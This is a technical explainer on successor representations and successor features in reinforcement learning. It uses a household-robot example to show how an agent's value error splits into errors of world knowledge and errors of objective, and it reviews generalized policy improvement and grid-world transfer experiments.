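# Using successor features to separate errors of world knowledge from errors of objective

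## Value, successor representations and successor features

Successor features express an agent's estimate of future reward as the product of two factors: a forecast of how often the agent will meet each feature of its surroundings, and the reward it attaches to each feature. They belong to reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent, such as a program or an animal, can learn from experience to choose actions that bring reward. Engineers use them mostly for transfer, in which an agent reuses what it has learned when its rewards change. Neuroscientists and psychologists use a close relative, the successor representation, to model learning in rats and people. Because both methods keep the forecast separate from the reward, they also suggest a way to find out why an agent fails in an unfamiliar place.

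Suppose that a household robot has learned to drive from the hall of a flat through a corridor to its charging dock. When its owner moves to a new flat, the robot drives into the laundry room and stays there until its battery is empty. It may have wrongly predicted that the laundry door would lead to the dock. Or its prediction may have been right and its objective wrong, because training attached the reward to the green tiles under the old dock, and the laundry room has green tiles too. Both errors produce the same behaviour and the same inflated estimate of the laundry room's value. The repairs differ, since new experience of the flat would correct a wrong prediction, but a robot that values green tiles would keep seeking them even if its predictions were perfect.

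### States, policies and value

A state is a description of the agent's situation, such as the room the robot is in. In each state the agent takes an action, and the dynamics of the environment, P(s′|s, a), give the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. Each state s has an expected reward r(s), which may be negative. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward k steps away the weight γ^k. Together the states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor form a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

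The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

The expectation averages over both the policy's choices and the environment's randomness, so a state has a value only relative to a policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expected sum when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. An agent that knows its action values can act well by choosing the action with the largest value.

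### From the value sum to the successor representation

For a given policy, the policy and the dynamics combine into one table of step probabilities, T(s, s′), which is the sum over actions of π(a|s) P(s′|s, a). Let r be the list of rewards, one for each state. The expected reward one step ahead is then Tr, two steps ahead it is T²r, and the values of all states together are

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = Mr,

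where I is the identity matrix. The bracket is a geometric series. Multiplying it by (I − γT) cancels every term except I, and therefore M = (I − γT)⁻¹. This matrix is the successor representation, often shortened to SR. Its entry M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, in *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, use exactly this form to model how the brain represents places.

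The robot's first flat gives a small example. The hall always leads to the corridor, the corridor always leads to the dock, and the run ends at the dock. With γ = 0.9 the series stops after three terms, because no run lasts longer than that, and M is:

| Start | Visits to hall | Visits to corridor | Visits to dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 1 |

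In the top row of M, the robot starts in the hall (weight 1), is in the corridor after one step (0.9) and reaches the dock after two (0.81). Suppose the reward is −1 in the hall and in the corridor, because carpet drains the battery, and 10 at the dock. The values are then −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 for the hall, −1 + 9 = 8 for the corridor and 10 for the dock. If the dock's reward drops to 2, M does not have to be recomputed. The same top row gives the hall a value of −1 − 0.9 + 1.62 = −0.28, so a trip to the dock is no longer worthwhile.

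Authors differ on whether the count includes the present state. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a long review of the field, starts the count at the next state, which makes the matrix T(I − γT)⁻¹ and the hall's row 0, 1, 0.9. The choice shifts every number by one step and changes nothing of substance, but it can confuse a reader who compares two papers. The figures for the robot include the present state.

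### How an agent learns the matrix

An agent rarely knows T, so it usually cannot compute M by inverting a matrix. It can instead learn M from experience with temporal-difference learning, which researchers first used to estimate values. The method corrects an estimate using a slightly later one. After a step from s to s′, the agent compares its old estimate V(s) with r(s) + γV(s′), which includes one piece of real experience, and moves V(s) a fraction η of the way towards it. Their difference is the prediction error, and η is the learning rate.

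Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation and applied the same machinery to it. In place of the reward, the update uses a marker for the state that the agent has just occupied:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + η [ 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·) ].

M(s, ·) is the row of M for state s, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the position for s and zeros elsewhere. The error is a list with one entry for each state, whereas in value learning it is a single number.

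In the robot's flat, learning starts with a matrix of zeros and η set to 1, which is safe only because every step in this flat is certain. On the first run, each row gains only a 1 for its own state. On the second, the hall's row picks up the corridor (1, 0.9, 0) and the corridor's row picks up the dock (0, 1, 0.9). The hall's row is complete only after the third run. Information about the dock moves back one room per run, and it reaches the hall only if the robot starts from the hall again. This requirement determines which changes the learner can cope with later.

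Dayan was concerned with generalization, meaning how far learning about one state should change the estimate for another. He proposed that states should have similar representations when their successors are similar. In his navigation task, the learned representation was distributed, so a location corresponded to a pattern over the many places the agent could expect to reach from it, rather than to a single label. In an earlier paper, *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, he had already found that a learned recoding of the input improved performance on a grid task.

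Two squares on opposite sides of a wall, for example, may be close together but have very different futures, and therefore dissimilar successor representations. In simulations by Stachenfeld and colleagues, the representation of a place fades evenly in all directions in an empty room, but stops abruptly at a barrier if there is one.

### Successor features

A table with a row and a column for every state is feasible for a small flat and hopeless for camera images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced counts of states with counts of features. They begin with basic features φ, a short list of measured properties of a state or a transition, and assume that reward is a weighted sum of them:

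r = φ · w.

The reward weights w are the numbers that turn features into reward. The assumption excludes no reward function, as Barreto and colleagues point out, since one of the features may be the reward itself. Putting φ · w in the place of r throughout the value sum, and taking w outside the expectation, gives

V(s) = ψ(s) · w, with ψ(s) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

The list ψ holds the successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of the basic features under the policy. When φ has one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, ψ is the corresponding row of M, so the successor representation is a special case of successor features.

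Two features, carpet and dock, are enough for the robot's flat. The hall and the corridor have φ = (1, 0), the dock has φ = (0, 1), and the weights are w = (−1, 10). Starting from the hall, the expected discounted totals are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for carpet and 0.81 for dock. The value is 1.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, as before. The hall and the corridor now share one entry because they have the same features, which saves a lot of entries when there are thousands of rooms rather than three.

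Successor features obey a recursion of the same form as the one for values:

ψ(s) = φ(s) + γ E[ ψ(s′) ].

For the hall, this gives (1, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0.9) = (1.9, 0.81). The recursion for ψ has the same form as the one for V, with the basic features in place of the reward, so any method that can learn values can also learn ψ. Barreto and colleagues define φ on transitions and ψ on state-action pairs, which yields action values directly. Learning w is easier than learning ψ because the agent observes features and rewards together and can fit the weights by ordinary regression, without forecasting.

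### Between stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning has two main families of methods, which differ in what the agent stores. A model-free learner stores the values themselves. It can act at once by looking them up, but a stored value does not show which reward or which door produced it. A model-based learner stores estimates of single steps, P(s′|s, a) and r, and computes values from them when it has to decide. One standard procedure, value iteration, repeatedly sweeps through all the states, replacing each state's value with the highest value available from any action, given the current estimates. The work in each sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

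For N states, a learner with a successor representation stores N² expected visit counts and a list of rewards. At decision time, it multiplies each count in one row by the matching reward and adds the products. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example. A man usually drives home from work and sometimes takes the subway to a bar. A model-based learner stores the links from office to subway and from subway to bar, and follows them mentally. With a successor representation, the man instead stores how often he expects to get from the office to the car, home, the subway and the bar, whatever the route. If the bar halves its prices, he can revalue the office at once. But if the subway line to the bar closes, his stored count for the bar is out of date, and nothing in the office's row shows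 this.

### Three kinds of revaluation

Psychologists use such changes to find out what a learner has stored. The learner first trains from a starting state. The experimenter then changes something further along and lets the learner experience the change without travelling there from the start. Finally, the learner has to choose from the starting state without further practice.

Reward revaluation changes the rewards at distant states. Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with two chains of states. State 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, which pays 10 dollars, while state 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which pays 1 dollar. After training, the experimenter swaps the payments, and the learner starts again from state 3 or 4 and finds 1 dollar at state 5 and 10 dollars at state 6. State 2 is now the right choice at the start. A model-free learner still picks state 1, because it has not revisited states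 1 and 2 and so keeps their old values. A successor learner still expects state 1 to lead to 5 and state 2 to lead to 6, so it combines these expectations with the new payments and picks state 2, as does a model-based learner.

In transition revaluation, the rewards stay in place and the connections change, so that 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. State 2 is again the right choice, and the model-based learner finds it. The successor learner fails because it has corrected the rows for states 3 and 4 but not those for 1 and 2. The same thing happens to the robot if someone locks the door between corridor and dock and shows it the locked door only from the corridor. The corridor's row loses its entry for the dock, but the hall's row stays at 1, 0.9, 0.81. The robot still computes a value of 6.2 for the hall, although a trip that ends at the locked door is worth −1.9.

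Policy revaluation changes only a reward, but at a state that the old policy rarely visited, so the best later action changes too. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) tests this in a simulated maze. The agent made many trips to a reward in one place, which taught it to turn away from the opposite corner. A larger reward then appeared in that corner, and the agent learned of it by starting there. From the original starting point, its expected visits to the corner were close to zero, so multiplying them by the larger reward added almost nothing to the value. The agent therefore headed for the old, smaller reward. Value iteration solves the problem because it recomputes the best action in every state.

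| Learner | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (stores values) | fails | fails | fails |
| Successor representation (stores expected visits) | passes | fails | fails |
| Model-based (stores single steps) | passes | passes | passes |

Russek and colleagues regard these differences as categorical and found no parameter settings under which a learner that failed one of their tests would pass it. But the middle row of the table describes only a learner that updates M from its own journeys, as in Dayan's rule. They also simulated an agent that stores single steps and rebuilds M from them before each choice. This agent adapted to a blocked passage but still failed policy revaluation. Another agent replayed 10,000 remembered steps between trials, assuming the best action under the new rewards at each one, and passed all the tests. A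 learner that passes transition revaluation may therefore still be using a successor representation.

Failing a revaluation test can also be misleading. Musial and colleagues simulated successor learners in a ten-state task, and the expected pattern appeared only when the discount factor was low, so that distant rewards counted for little. With weak discounting, the same learners failed every kind of revaluation, including reward revaluation, and looked model-free. The table gives predictions for clean cases, so an experimenter has to check by simulation that a particular task is one of them.

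### Knowledge, objective and the policy between them

On a simple reading of the equation V = ψ · w, ψ is what the agent knows about the world and w is what it wants. Barreto and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that the representation decouples the environment's dynamics from the rewards, and that only the relevant part needs relearning when one of them changes. On this reading, the robot's error in the laundry room is easy to diagnose. If ψ at the laundry door includes a dock that is not there, the robot misjudged what would happen. If ψ is correct but w has a large entry for green tiles, the robot valued the wrong thing.

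This reading depends on the condition that ψ belongs to one policy. The step probabilities T used to compute ψ already combine the environment's dynamics with the agent's own choices. In a maze that Carvalho and colleagues use as an illustration, the expected discounted number of visits to one square, from the same starting point, is 0.16 for an agent that moves at random and 0.66 for an agent that takes the shortest path to the goal. The walls are the same in both cases. Expected counts can therefore be wrong for the policy an agent should follow now, even if the agent has every fact about the environment right. This happens in policy revaluation, where the connections are unchanged and the agent has learned the new reward correctly, but the error is in ψ because the stored counts describe a policy the agent adopted for its old rewards.

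## Splitting one value error by hand

The split is easiest to follow when the agent's policy stays fixed, because wrong expected counts then come from a wrong picture of the surroundings and not from a change in behaviour. Suppose the household robot always follows the left-hand wall when it leaves the hall of its new flat. On four runs in five, the wall leads it to the dock, where the run ends. On the remaining one in five, someone has shut the door to the dock, so the robot follows the wall into the laundry room and the run ends there.

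Two basic features describe a run. One equals 1 when the robot enters the laundry room, and the other equals 1 when it enters the dock. The robot arrives in a single transition, so no discount applies and the hall's true successor features are ψ = (0.2, 0.8). The owner values reaching the laundry room at 0 and reaching the dock at 10, so the true weights are w = (0, 10) and the true value of the hall is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.

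The robot expects to find the door shut on three runs in five. Because of its training on green tiles, it also assigns a reward of 10 to the laundry room and 0 to the dock. Hats mark the robot's own quantities, so ψ̂ = (0.6, 0.4) and ŵ = (10, 0). The predicted value is V̂ = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and the value error is 6 − 8 = −2. The flat and its numbers are illustrative, and the arithmetic is not taken from a published study.

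### Three terms

Let Δψ = ψ̂ − ψ = (0.4, −0.4) be the error in the counts and Δw = ŵ − w = (10, −10) the error in the weights. Putting ψ + Δψ in place of ψ̂ and w + Δw in place of ŵ, and multiplying out, gives

V̂ − V = (ψ + Δψ) · (w + Δw) − ψ · w = Δψ · w + ψ · Δw + Δψ · Δw.

The occupancy term, Δψ · w, multiplies the error in the counts by the true weights, which gives 0.4 × 0 − 0.4 × 10 = −4. The reward term, ψ · Δw, multiplies the true counts by the error in the weights, which gives 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. The product of the two errors, Δψ · Δw, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = +8. The three terms add up to the value error of −2.

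The same numbers come from comparing the predictions of four robots, with right or wrong counts and right or wrong weights:

| | True weights (0, 10) | Robot's weights (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| True counts (0.2, 0.8) | 8 | 2 |
| Robot's counts (0.6, 0.4) | 4 | 6 |

A robot with only the wrong counts would predict 4, which is 4 too low. A robot with only the wrong weights would predict 2, which is 6 too low. If the two errors added up, a robot with both faults would predict −2, but it actually predicts 6, and the product term accounts for the difference of 8. This term is positive because the robot overestimates its visits to the room it overvalues and underestimates its visits to the dock, which it undervalues. It is larger in magnitude than either of the other terms, and it brings the total error close to zero, at −2.

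Slightly different counts would hide both faults. With ψ̂ = (0.8, 0.2) and the same wrong weights, the robot would predict 8. The three terms would be −6, −6 and +12, which sum to a value error of zero.

Because errors can cancel, the value error is also a poor measure of progress. Experience of the flat can correct the robot's counts from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8) without changing the weights. The prediction then falls from 6 to 2, and the value error grows from −2 to −6, even though the robot's knowledge of the flat has improved.

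Economists have used the same algebra for half a century to study wage gaps. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* (Jann, 2008) describes the method. A group's average wage is the sum of its average characteristics, such as years of education and work experience, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much that characteristic adds to pay. The gap between two groups then has three parts, which come from differences in characteristics, differences in coefficients and the interaction between the two. If the robot is one group and the truth is the other, these are the occupancy, reward and product terms.

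Jann warns that the part that characteristics do not explain, which researchers often interpret as discrimination, also includes the effect of anything relevant that is missing from the data. Similarly, if the robot's features omit a rewarded property, that property's effect would appear in the reward term.

Each term also splits by feature. The laundry room contributes +2 to the reward term of −6, and the dock contributes −8, so most of the error in this term comes from the robot giving the dock no reward weight. Jann shows that such a breakdown of the coefficient part makes sense only for variables with a natural zero. Visit counts have a natural zero. If a feature were a temperature in degrees Celsius, whose zero is arbitrary, moving the zero point would shift part of the reward term between the temperature and the constant part of the reward without changing the total.

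### Which error to correct first

An analyst who wants to divide the error between two causes has to assign the product term to one or both of them. One way is to correct the robot's faults one at a time and note how much each correction changes the prediction. Correcting the weights first moves the prediction from 6 to 4, so the wrong weights account for +2 of the error. Correcting the counts then moves it from 4 to 8, so the wrong counts account for −4. If the counts are corrected first, the prediction moves from 6 to 2, and correcting the weights then moves it from 2 to 8. In this order, the wrong counts account for +4 and the wrong weights for −6.

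| Convention | Occupancy term | Reward term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the weights first | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Correct the counts first | +4 | −6 | −2 |
| Average the two orders | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Both signs change with the order. The robot's misjudgement of the flat makes it too pessimistic in the top row and too optimistic in the middle row.

The rows correspond to different questions. The −4 is the error that the wrong counts would cause in a robot with the right objective. The −6 is the error that would remain if the robot knew the flat perfectly but kept its present objective. Someone worried that the robot will keep seeking green tiles needs the −6.

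The average in the bottom row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among its contributors by averaging what each one adds across all possible orders. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend it for economic models in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*. They write that it is the only rule with four properties: the contributions add up exactly, the order of removal does not affect them, a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions are linear in the function under study. One of their worked examples splits a product of two variables equally between them. The robot's product term of 8 likewise adds 4 to each side, which turns −4 into 0 and −6 into −2.

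The occupancy term can be 0 even if the robot is wrong about the flat. Averaging the orders multiplies Δψ by the average of the true weights and the robot's weights, which is (5, 5). At those weights both places are worth the same, so confusing one with the other adds nothing to the term.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa used such averages in 1955 to compare death rates and other rates between populations of different composition. Her method multiplies the share of people in each category by the rate for that category, much as the robot's value is computed by multiplying counts by weights. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that her method is a special case of the one Blinder and Oaxaca published separately in 1973.

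Percentages are a poor way to report these results. Audoly and colleagues caution that reading contributions as shares can mislead when some are negative. In the top row of the table, the wrong counts would account for 200 per cent of the error and the wrong weights for −100 per cent.

More data cannot settle which row is right, because all three rows come from the same four predictions. Oaxaca called the corresponding choice in wage studies an "index number problem". Sometimes there is an outside reason for a choice. Jann explains that if employers underpay women but pay men correctly, the men's coefficients are the proper standard. Without such a reason, economists have used a plain average, an average weighted by group size, or the coefficients from a regression on both groups together.

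The owner's reward supplies a standard for only one of the robot's two errors, the error in its counts. If that error is multiplied by the true weights, an exact two-part split has to multiply the error in the weights by the robot's counts, which are also wrong. Using the true weights for one error and the true counts for the other requires a third term, the product of the two errors.

### An exact split without the true weights

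The expansion uses the true weights w, and so assumes that the correct reward is a weighted sum of the robot's own features. An observer may be able to record rewards without knowing any such weights. Adding and subtracting ψ · ŵ, the value of the true counts at the robot's weights, removes the need for them:

V̂ − V = (ψ̂ · ŵ − ψ · ŵ) + (ψ · ŵ − V).

Writing ψ and V as expected discounted sums of the features φₜ and the rewards rₜ along the path that the robot really takes gives

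V̂ − V = (ψ̂ − ψ) · ŵ + E[ Σ γᵗ (φₜ · ŵ − rₜ) ].

The left-hand part is the occupancy term, now calculated with the robot's weights. The right-hand part is the reward term, which adds up predicted minus actual reward along the true path. For the robot, the occupancy term is 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 0 = +4. The reward term is 0.2 × (10 − 0) + 0.8 × (0 − 10) = −6.

These are the figures for correcting the counts first. The occupancy term at the robot's weights is +4, the sum of the earlier −4 and the product term of +8. The identity has two terms only because it fixes the order of the corrections.

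Closely related identities appear in proofs of the simulation lemma, a standard result that compares the values of one policy in two environments. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a version that splits the difference into errors in transition probabilities and errors in rewards at each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the opposite order, adding the reward error along the model's predicted path to the error from wrong dynamics at the true reward. For the robot, these would be +2 and −4. The proof then replaces both errors with upper bounds on their size, which removes the signs that show cancellation.

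The occupancy term can be broken down further to show where on the path the forecast fails. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), a proof unrolls a value difference into one-step errors along the true path. The same step works for successor features:

ψ̂(s) − ψ(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) ], with e(s) = ψ̂(s) − φ(s) − γ E[ ψ̂(s′) ].

Here e(s) is the forecast stored for a state minus the forecast that the next state implies. In the example of the locked dock door in the robot's first flat, the hall's row was still (1, 0.9, 0.81), and the corridor's row had become (0, 1, 0). The mismatch at the hall is (1, 0.9, 0.81) − (1, 0, 0) − 0.9 × (0, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 0.81), and at the corridor it is zero. The dock has a weight of 10, so the hall accounts for the whole error of 8.1, the difference between the predicted 6.2 and the true −1.9.

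The drawback of fixing the order is that, when the robot meets something entirely new, the chosen order alone determines whether the error is classed as one of world knowledge or of objective. Suppose the new flat has a staircase, the robot falls down it on one run in ten, and the owner counts a fall as −50. There were no stairs in training, so the robot's expected count and weight for falls are both 0, which makes the predicted value 5 too high. The exact split multiplies the error in the count by the robot's weight of 0, so the whole +5 goes in the reward term. Correcting the weights first multiplies the error in the weight by the robot's count of 0, so the whole +5 goes in the occupancy term.

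### Measuring the two terms

The exact split leads to a procedure that an observer can carry out in any setting where the robot can make repeated runs:

1. Stop the robot's learning, fix its policy and choose a starting state. Read off ψ̂ for that state and ŵ, and multiply them to get the predicted value.
2. Run the policy from that state many times in the new setting. At each step, record the robot's own features φₜ and the correct reward rₜ.
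3. For each run, add up the features with the discount weights γᵗ. The average over all runs is an estimate of the true ψ.
4. Subtract this average from ψ̂ and multiply the result by ŵ. This is the occupancy term.
5. At each step, subtract rₜ from φₜ · ŵ. Add up the differences with the same discount weights and average over the runs. This is the reward term.
6. Check that the two terms add up to the predicted value minus the average discounted reward.

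If 20 of 100 runs end in the laundry room, the procedure returns +4 for the occupancy term and −6 for the reward term. If 25 end there, it returns +3.5 and −5. These add up to −1.5, which is the predicted value of 6 minus the average reward of 7.5. The check in step 6 holds exactly for any sample, so it catches mistakes in the calculation but not sampling error. With 100 runs, the standard error is 0.4 for the occupancy term and 0.8 for the reward term. Jann complains that most wage-gap studies report the parts without their standard errors.

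An observer who cannot restart the robot at will may have to work from one long recording. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) proves that temporal-difference learning can estimate successor features from a single trajectory if the features stay fixed. The bound on the data needed depends on the number of features only through its logarithm. The observer can also choose the weights after making the recording, and so can use the same data to evaluate the wrong counts at the robot's weights, the owner's or an average of the two.

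The procedure requires access to φ, ψ̂ and ŵ inside the agent, which rules out model-free learners. If the agent has a full successor representation, with one entry per state, an observer can also recover the step probabilities it implies. Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the matrix M has an inverse. The implied step probabilities are therefore T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, and the observer can compare them with the real ones door by door. Shared features generally lose this information. For example, a count of 0.6 for the laundry room does not show whether the robot is wrong about the door or about where the wall leads.

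Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the same two parts more roughly in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents controlled a simulated walker that had to stand. One agent received camera images, another received the walker's state directly, and a third received images through an improved encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features. For runs with different total rewards, they compared the actual total with the agent's reward estimates, which use φ, and its value estimates, which use ψ.

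The reward estimates rose with the actual total in all three agents. The value estimates followed the total closely in two agents but only weakly in the agent with plain images. Sun and colleagues concluded that poor image representations had mainly damaged the successor part and had left the basic features largely intact. The evidence supports their conclusion about where the fault was, but it does not measure the size of either term. They used rank correlations, which show whether two quantities rise together, not whether they are equal, so the correlations would not have detected reward estimates that were all too high by the same amount.

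In the new setting, the robot must also follow the policy that ψ̂ describes. If it began to push the door open, it would always reach the dock, and the true counts would become (0, 1). The occupancy term would then rise from 4 to 6, even though the robot's beliefs about the flat had not changed. A comparison with the best possible policy would need another term for the reward the robot loses by following its own policy.

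Somebody also has to state which reward is correct. Suppose the observer records the robot's training signal, which gives 10 for green tiles, instead of the owner's reward. The same runs then have a true value of 2, and the value error is +4. The occupancy term is still +4 because it does not depend on the recorded reward. The reward term changes from −6 to 0, which means the robot's objective has no error when measured against the training signal.

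## A grid world in which the goal moves

The hand calculation kept the robot's policy fixed. An agent whose goal moves has to change its policy, and its stored counts may then describe behaviour it should give up. Moving the goal is a good test of whether successor features separate knowledge from objective, because the reward moves while the surroundings stay the same.

Barreto and colleagues had such changes in mind when they wrote that successor features decouple dynamics from reward. Their examples include an animal that values water and food differently as it becomes thirsty or hungry, and a factory whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods vary. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, call the forecast ψ independent of the reward function. That is true for a fixed policy, but an agent usually chose its policy because of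 an earlier reward.

### Generalized policy improvement

Barreto and colleagues did not expect one forecast to serve every reward. Their agent keeps a library of policies, each with its own successor features, and combines them by generalized policy improvement (GPI). The method extends a classic result of Richard Bellman's, which says that choosing the highest-valued action under one policy's values gives a policy at least as good as the original. GPI does the same with the values of several policies at once:

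1. During training, the agent learns a policy πᵢ for each task i and stores its successor features ψᵢ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. When the reward changes, the agent fits new weights w to the rewards and features it observes.
3. In its present state, it computes ψᵢ(s, a) · w for every action and every stored policy.
4. It takes the action with the highest result and repeats the comparison in the next state, where a different stored policy may come out on top.

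The agent follows π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w. This comparison takes little computation with successor features, because the agent does not have to relearn each policy's values.

If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library. The agent could always continue with the stored policy that looks best now, and it departs from that policy only when another one offers more. It can even outperform the whole library if different policies are best in different states. If each estimated action value may be wrong by up to ε, Barreto and colleagues prove that

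Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

This compares the agent only with its own library. A second theorem compares it with the best possible policy for the new task, whose action values are Q*. Suppose that the stored policies were optimal for tasks with weights w₁, …, wₙ. Then

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the greatest length of a feature vector and ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those of task j. The proof starts from the nearest old task. At any step, its reward differs from the new one by at most φ_max times the distance between the weights, and over a whole run such differences add up to at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much. The factor 2 appears because the difference can count twice: the best new policy may earn more than the old task allowed, and the old policy may earn less than it used to.

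The theorem bounds the agent's loss but does not separate loss due to errors of knowledge from loss due to errors of objective. Barreto and colleagues use a single term, ε, for errors in both the stored ψ and the fitted w. A 2018 version, restated by Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, adds a separate term for any part of the reward that no weighting of the features can express. Both versions assume that the dynamics stay the same. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that also includes a mismatch in the transitions.

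### The first experiments

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space of four connected rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up twelve objects of three classes on the way. Each class had a reward between −1 and 1. Every 20,000 transitions, a new task began with newly drawn rewards, and the agent went through 250 tasks in all. Its features marked the goal and the class of an object, so the reward was an exact weighted sum of the features.

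One baseline was Q-learning, a standard model-free method, which started from scratch on each task. Another was a version of Q-learning that sometimes took its action from an old policy. The agent with successor features and GPI achieved more than twice the average return of the policy-reusing baseline, which achieved about twice that of plain Q-learning. The figures are averages over 30 runs with the best settings found for each method.

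In a further test without GPI, the agent carried over only its latest ψ from task to task. It still led the policy-reusing agent early on, but the two later improved at the same rate. The agent with GPI stayed ahead of both. The library therefore accounted for much of the lasting gain, as one would expect if a single ψ becomes outdated when the reward changes.

The other experiment used a simulated two-joint arm whose tip had to reach one of twelve targets. The agent trained on four of them, for 200,000 transitions each. Its performance on the other eight also improved during training, although it never learned a policy specifically for them. Barreto and colleagues had helped the agent by including the distance to each of the twelve targets among the features and by giving it the correct weights for whichever target was active. These choices made the reward term of the value error zero, so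 any remaining error had to come from ψ.

### A ten-by-ten grid

In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) studied what happens to a single ψ when the goal moves. Their agent moved up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid, with a 5 per cent chance of slipping sideways. Entering the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and the discount factor was 0.9. The features had one entry for each pair of cell and action, so the agent could represent every reward and every forecast exactly.

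The experimenters compared the successor-feature agent with fitted Q-iteration, which fits action values directly to batches of experience. On a single goal, both methods found a good route, but the successor-feature agent took longer because it also had to learn the reward weights w. The experimenters then moved the start and the goal by one cell every 400 episodes. At each move, they reset w to zero but kept the successor features ψ, while the Q-iteration agent kept its action values. The successor-feature agent lost much less performance at each move. It also did better than a copy of itself that relearned ψ from scratch.

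For the large moves, the goal moved to a different corner every 100 episodes, covering all four, and the agent always started in the opposite corner. Each time after the goal moved, the agent reduced its rate of random actions from 1 towards 0.1.

| Method | Average episode length, in steps |
|---|---|
| Successor features | 34.50 ± 2.17 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 99.46 ± 10.43 |

The shortest route between opposite corners takes 18 steps, so the successor-feature agent did well for an average that includes its exploration. But the loss measuring errors in ψ swung between very low and very high values throughout training, because the agent was rebuilding its forecast for each new goal. The changing policy did not cause all of this swing. Each episode ended at the goal, so moving the goal also moved the point where counting stopped, which changed the correct counts even for the old policy.

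The method failed when Lehnert and colleagues fixed the rate of random actions at 0.3 and changed the goal every 400 episodes. The agent learned to reach the first goal but then hit the 200-step limit on the goals that followed. When a goal similar to the first appeared again, the agent reached it easily. Lehnert and colleagues attribute the failure to the forecast, which they describe as a starting point that learning could not adapt to the new reward.

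Episode lengths alone cannot confirm that diagnosis. An agent that keeps walking to the old corner seldom meets the new reward, so it may also have failed to learn w. The successful run had a limit of 4,000 steps, which left far more time to find the goal by chance. A record of the agent's weights would have helped to separate the two errors. A large weight on the new goal would suggest that the error was in ψ, and a weight near zero would mean that the agent had not yet learned its objective.

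Lehnert (2021) repeated the comparison in *Encoding Reusable Knowledge in State Representations* with a different exploration method, where the agent starts with high estimates everywhere and lowers them as it visits places. Errors in ψ again rose sharply each time the goal changed. Keeping ψ shortened the episodes after both small and large moves of the goal, but after small moves, a Q-learning agent that kept its old action values did best. If most of the old route is still right, the old action values can be as good a starting point as the old ψ.

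Lehnert and Littman's work helps to explain where the advantage comes from. They prove that a learner with successor features and a learner with action values produce identical value estimates at every step if both use linear estimates, start from the same values, see the same transitions and use the same rule for the next action. The successor-feature learner must also have the correct weights from the start. Under these conditions, successor features do not help the learner learn the new policy's values faster. They can still provide a better first guess, since the old ψ multiplied by the new weights may be closer to the true values than the old values are.

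### How a change of reward reaches the forecast

Lehnert and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks that have the same four states and the same deterministic transitions. In state 1, action a leads to state 2. In state 2, the agent can take action a to state 3 or action b to state 4, and it receives no reward afterwards. One task gives a reward of 1 for taking a in state 2, and the other gives a reward of 1 for taking b there. The optimal policies therefore take different actions in state 2, and the successor features of state 1 differ because they include that step. Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features learned for one optimal policy do not transfer to another and can serve only as a starting point for further learning.

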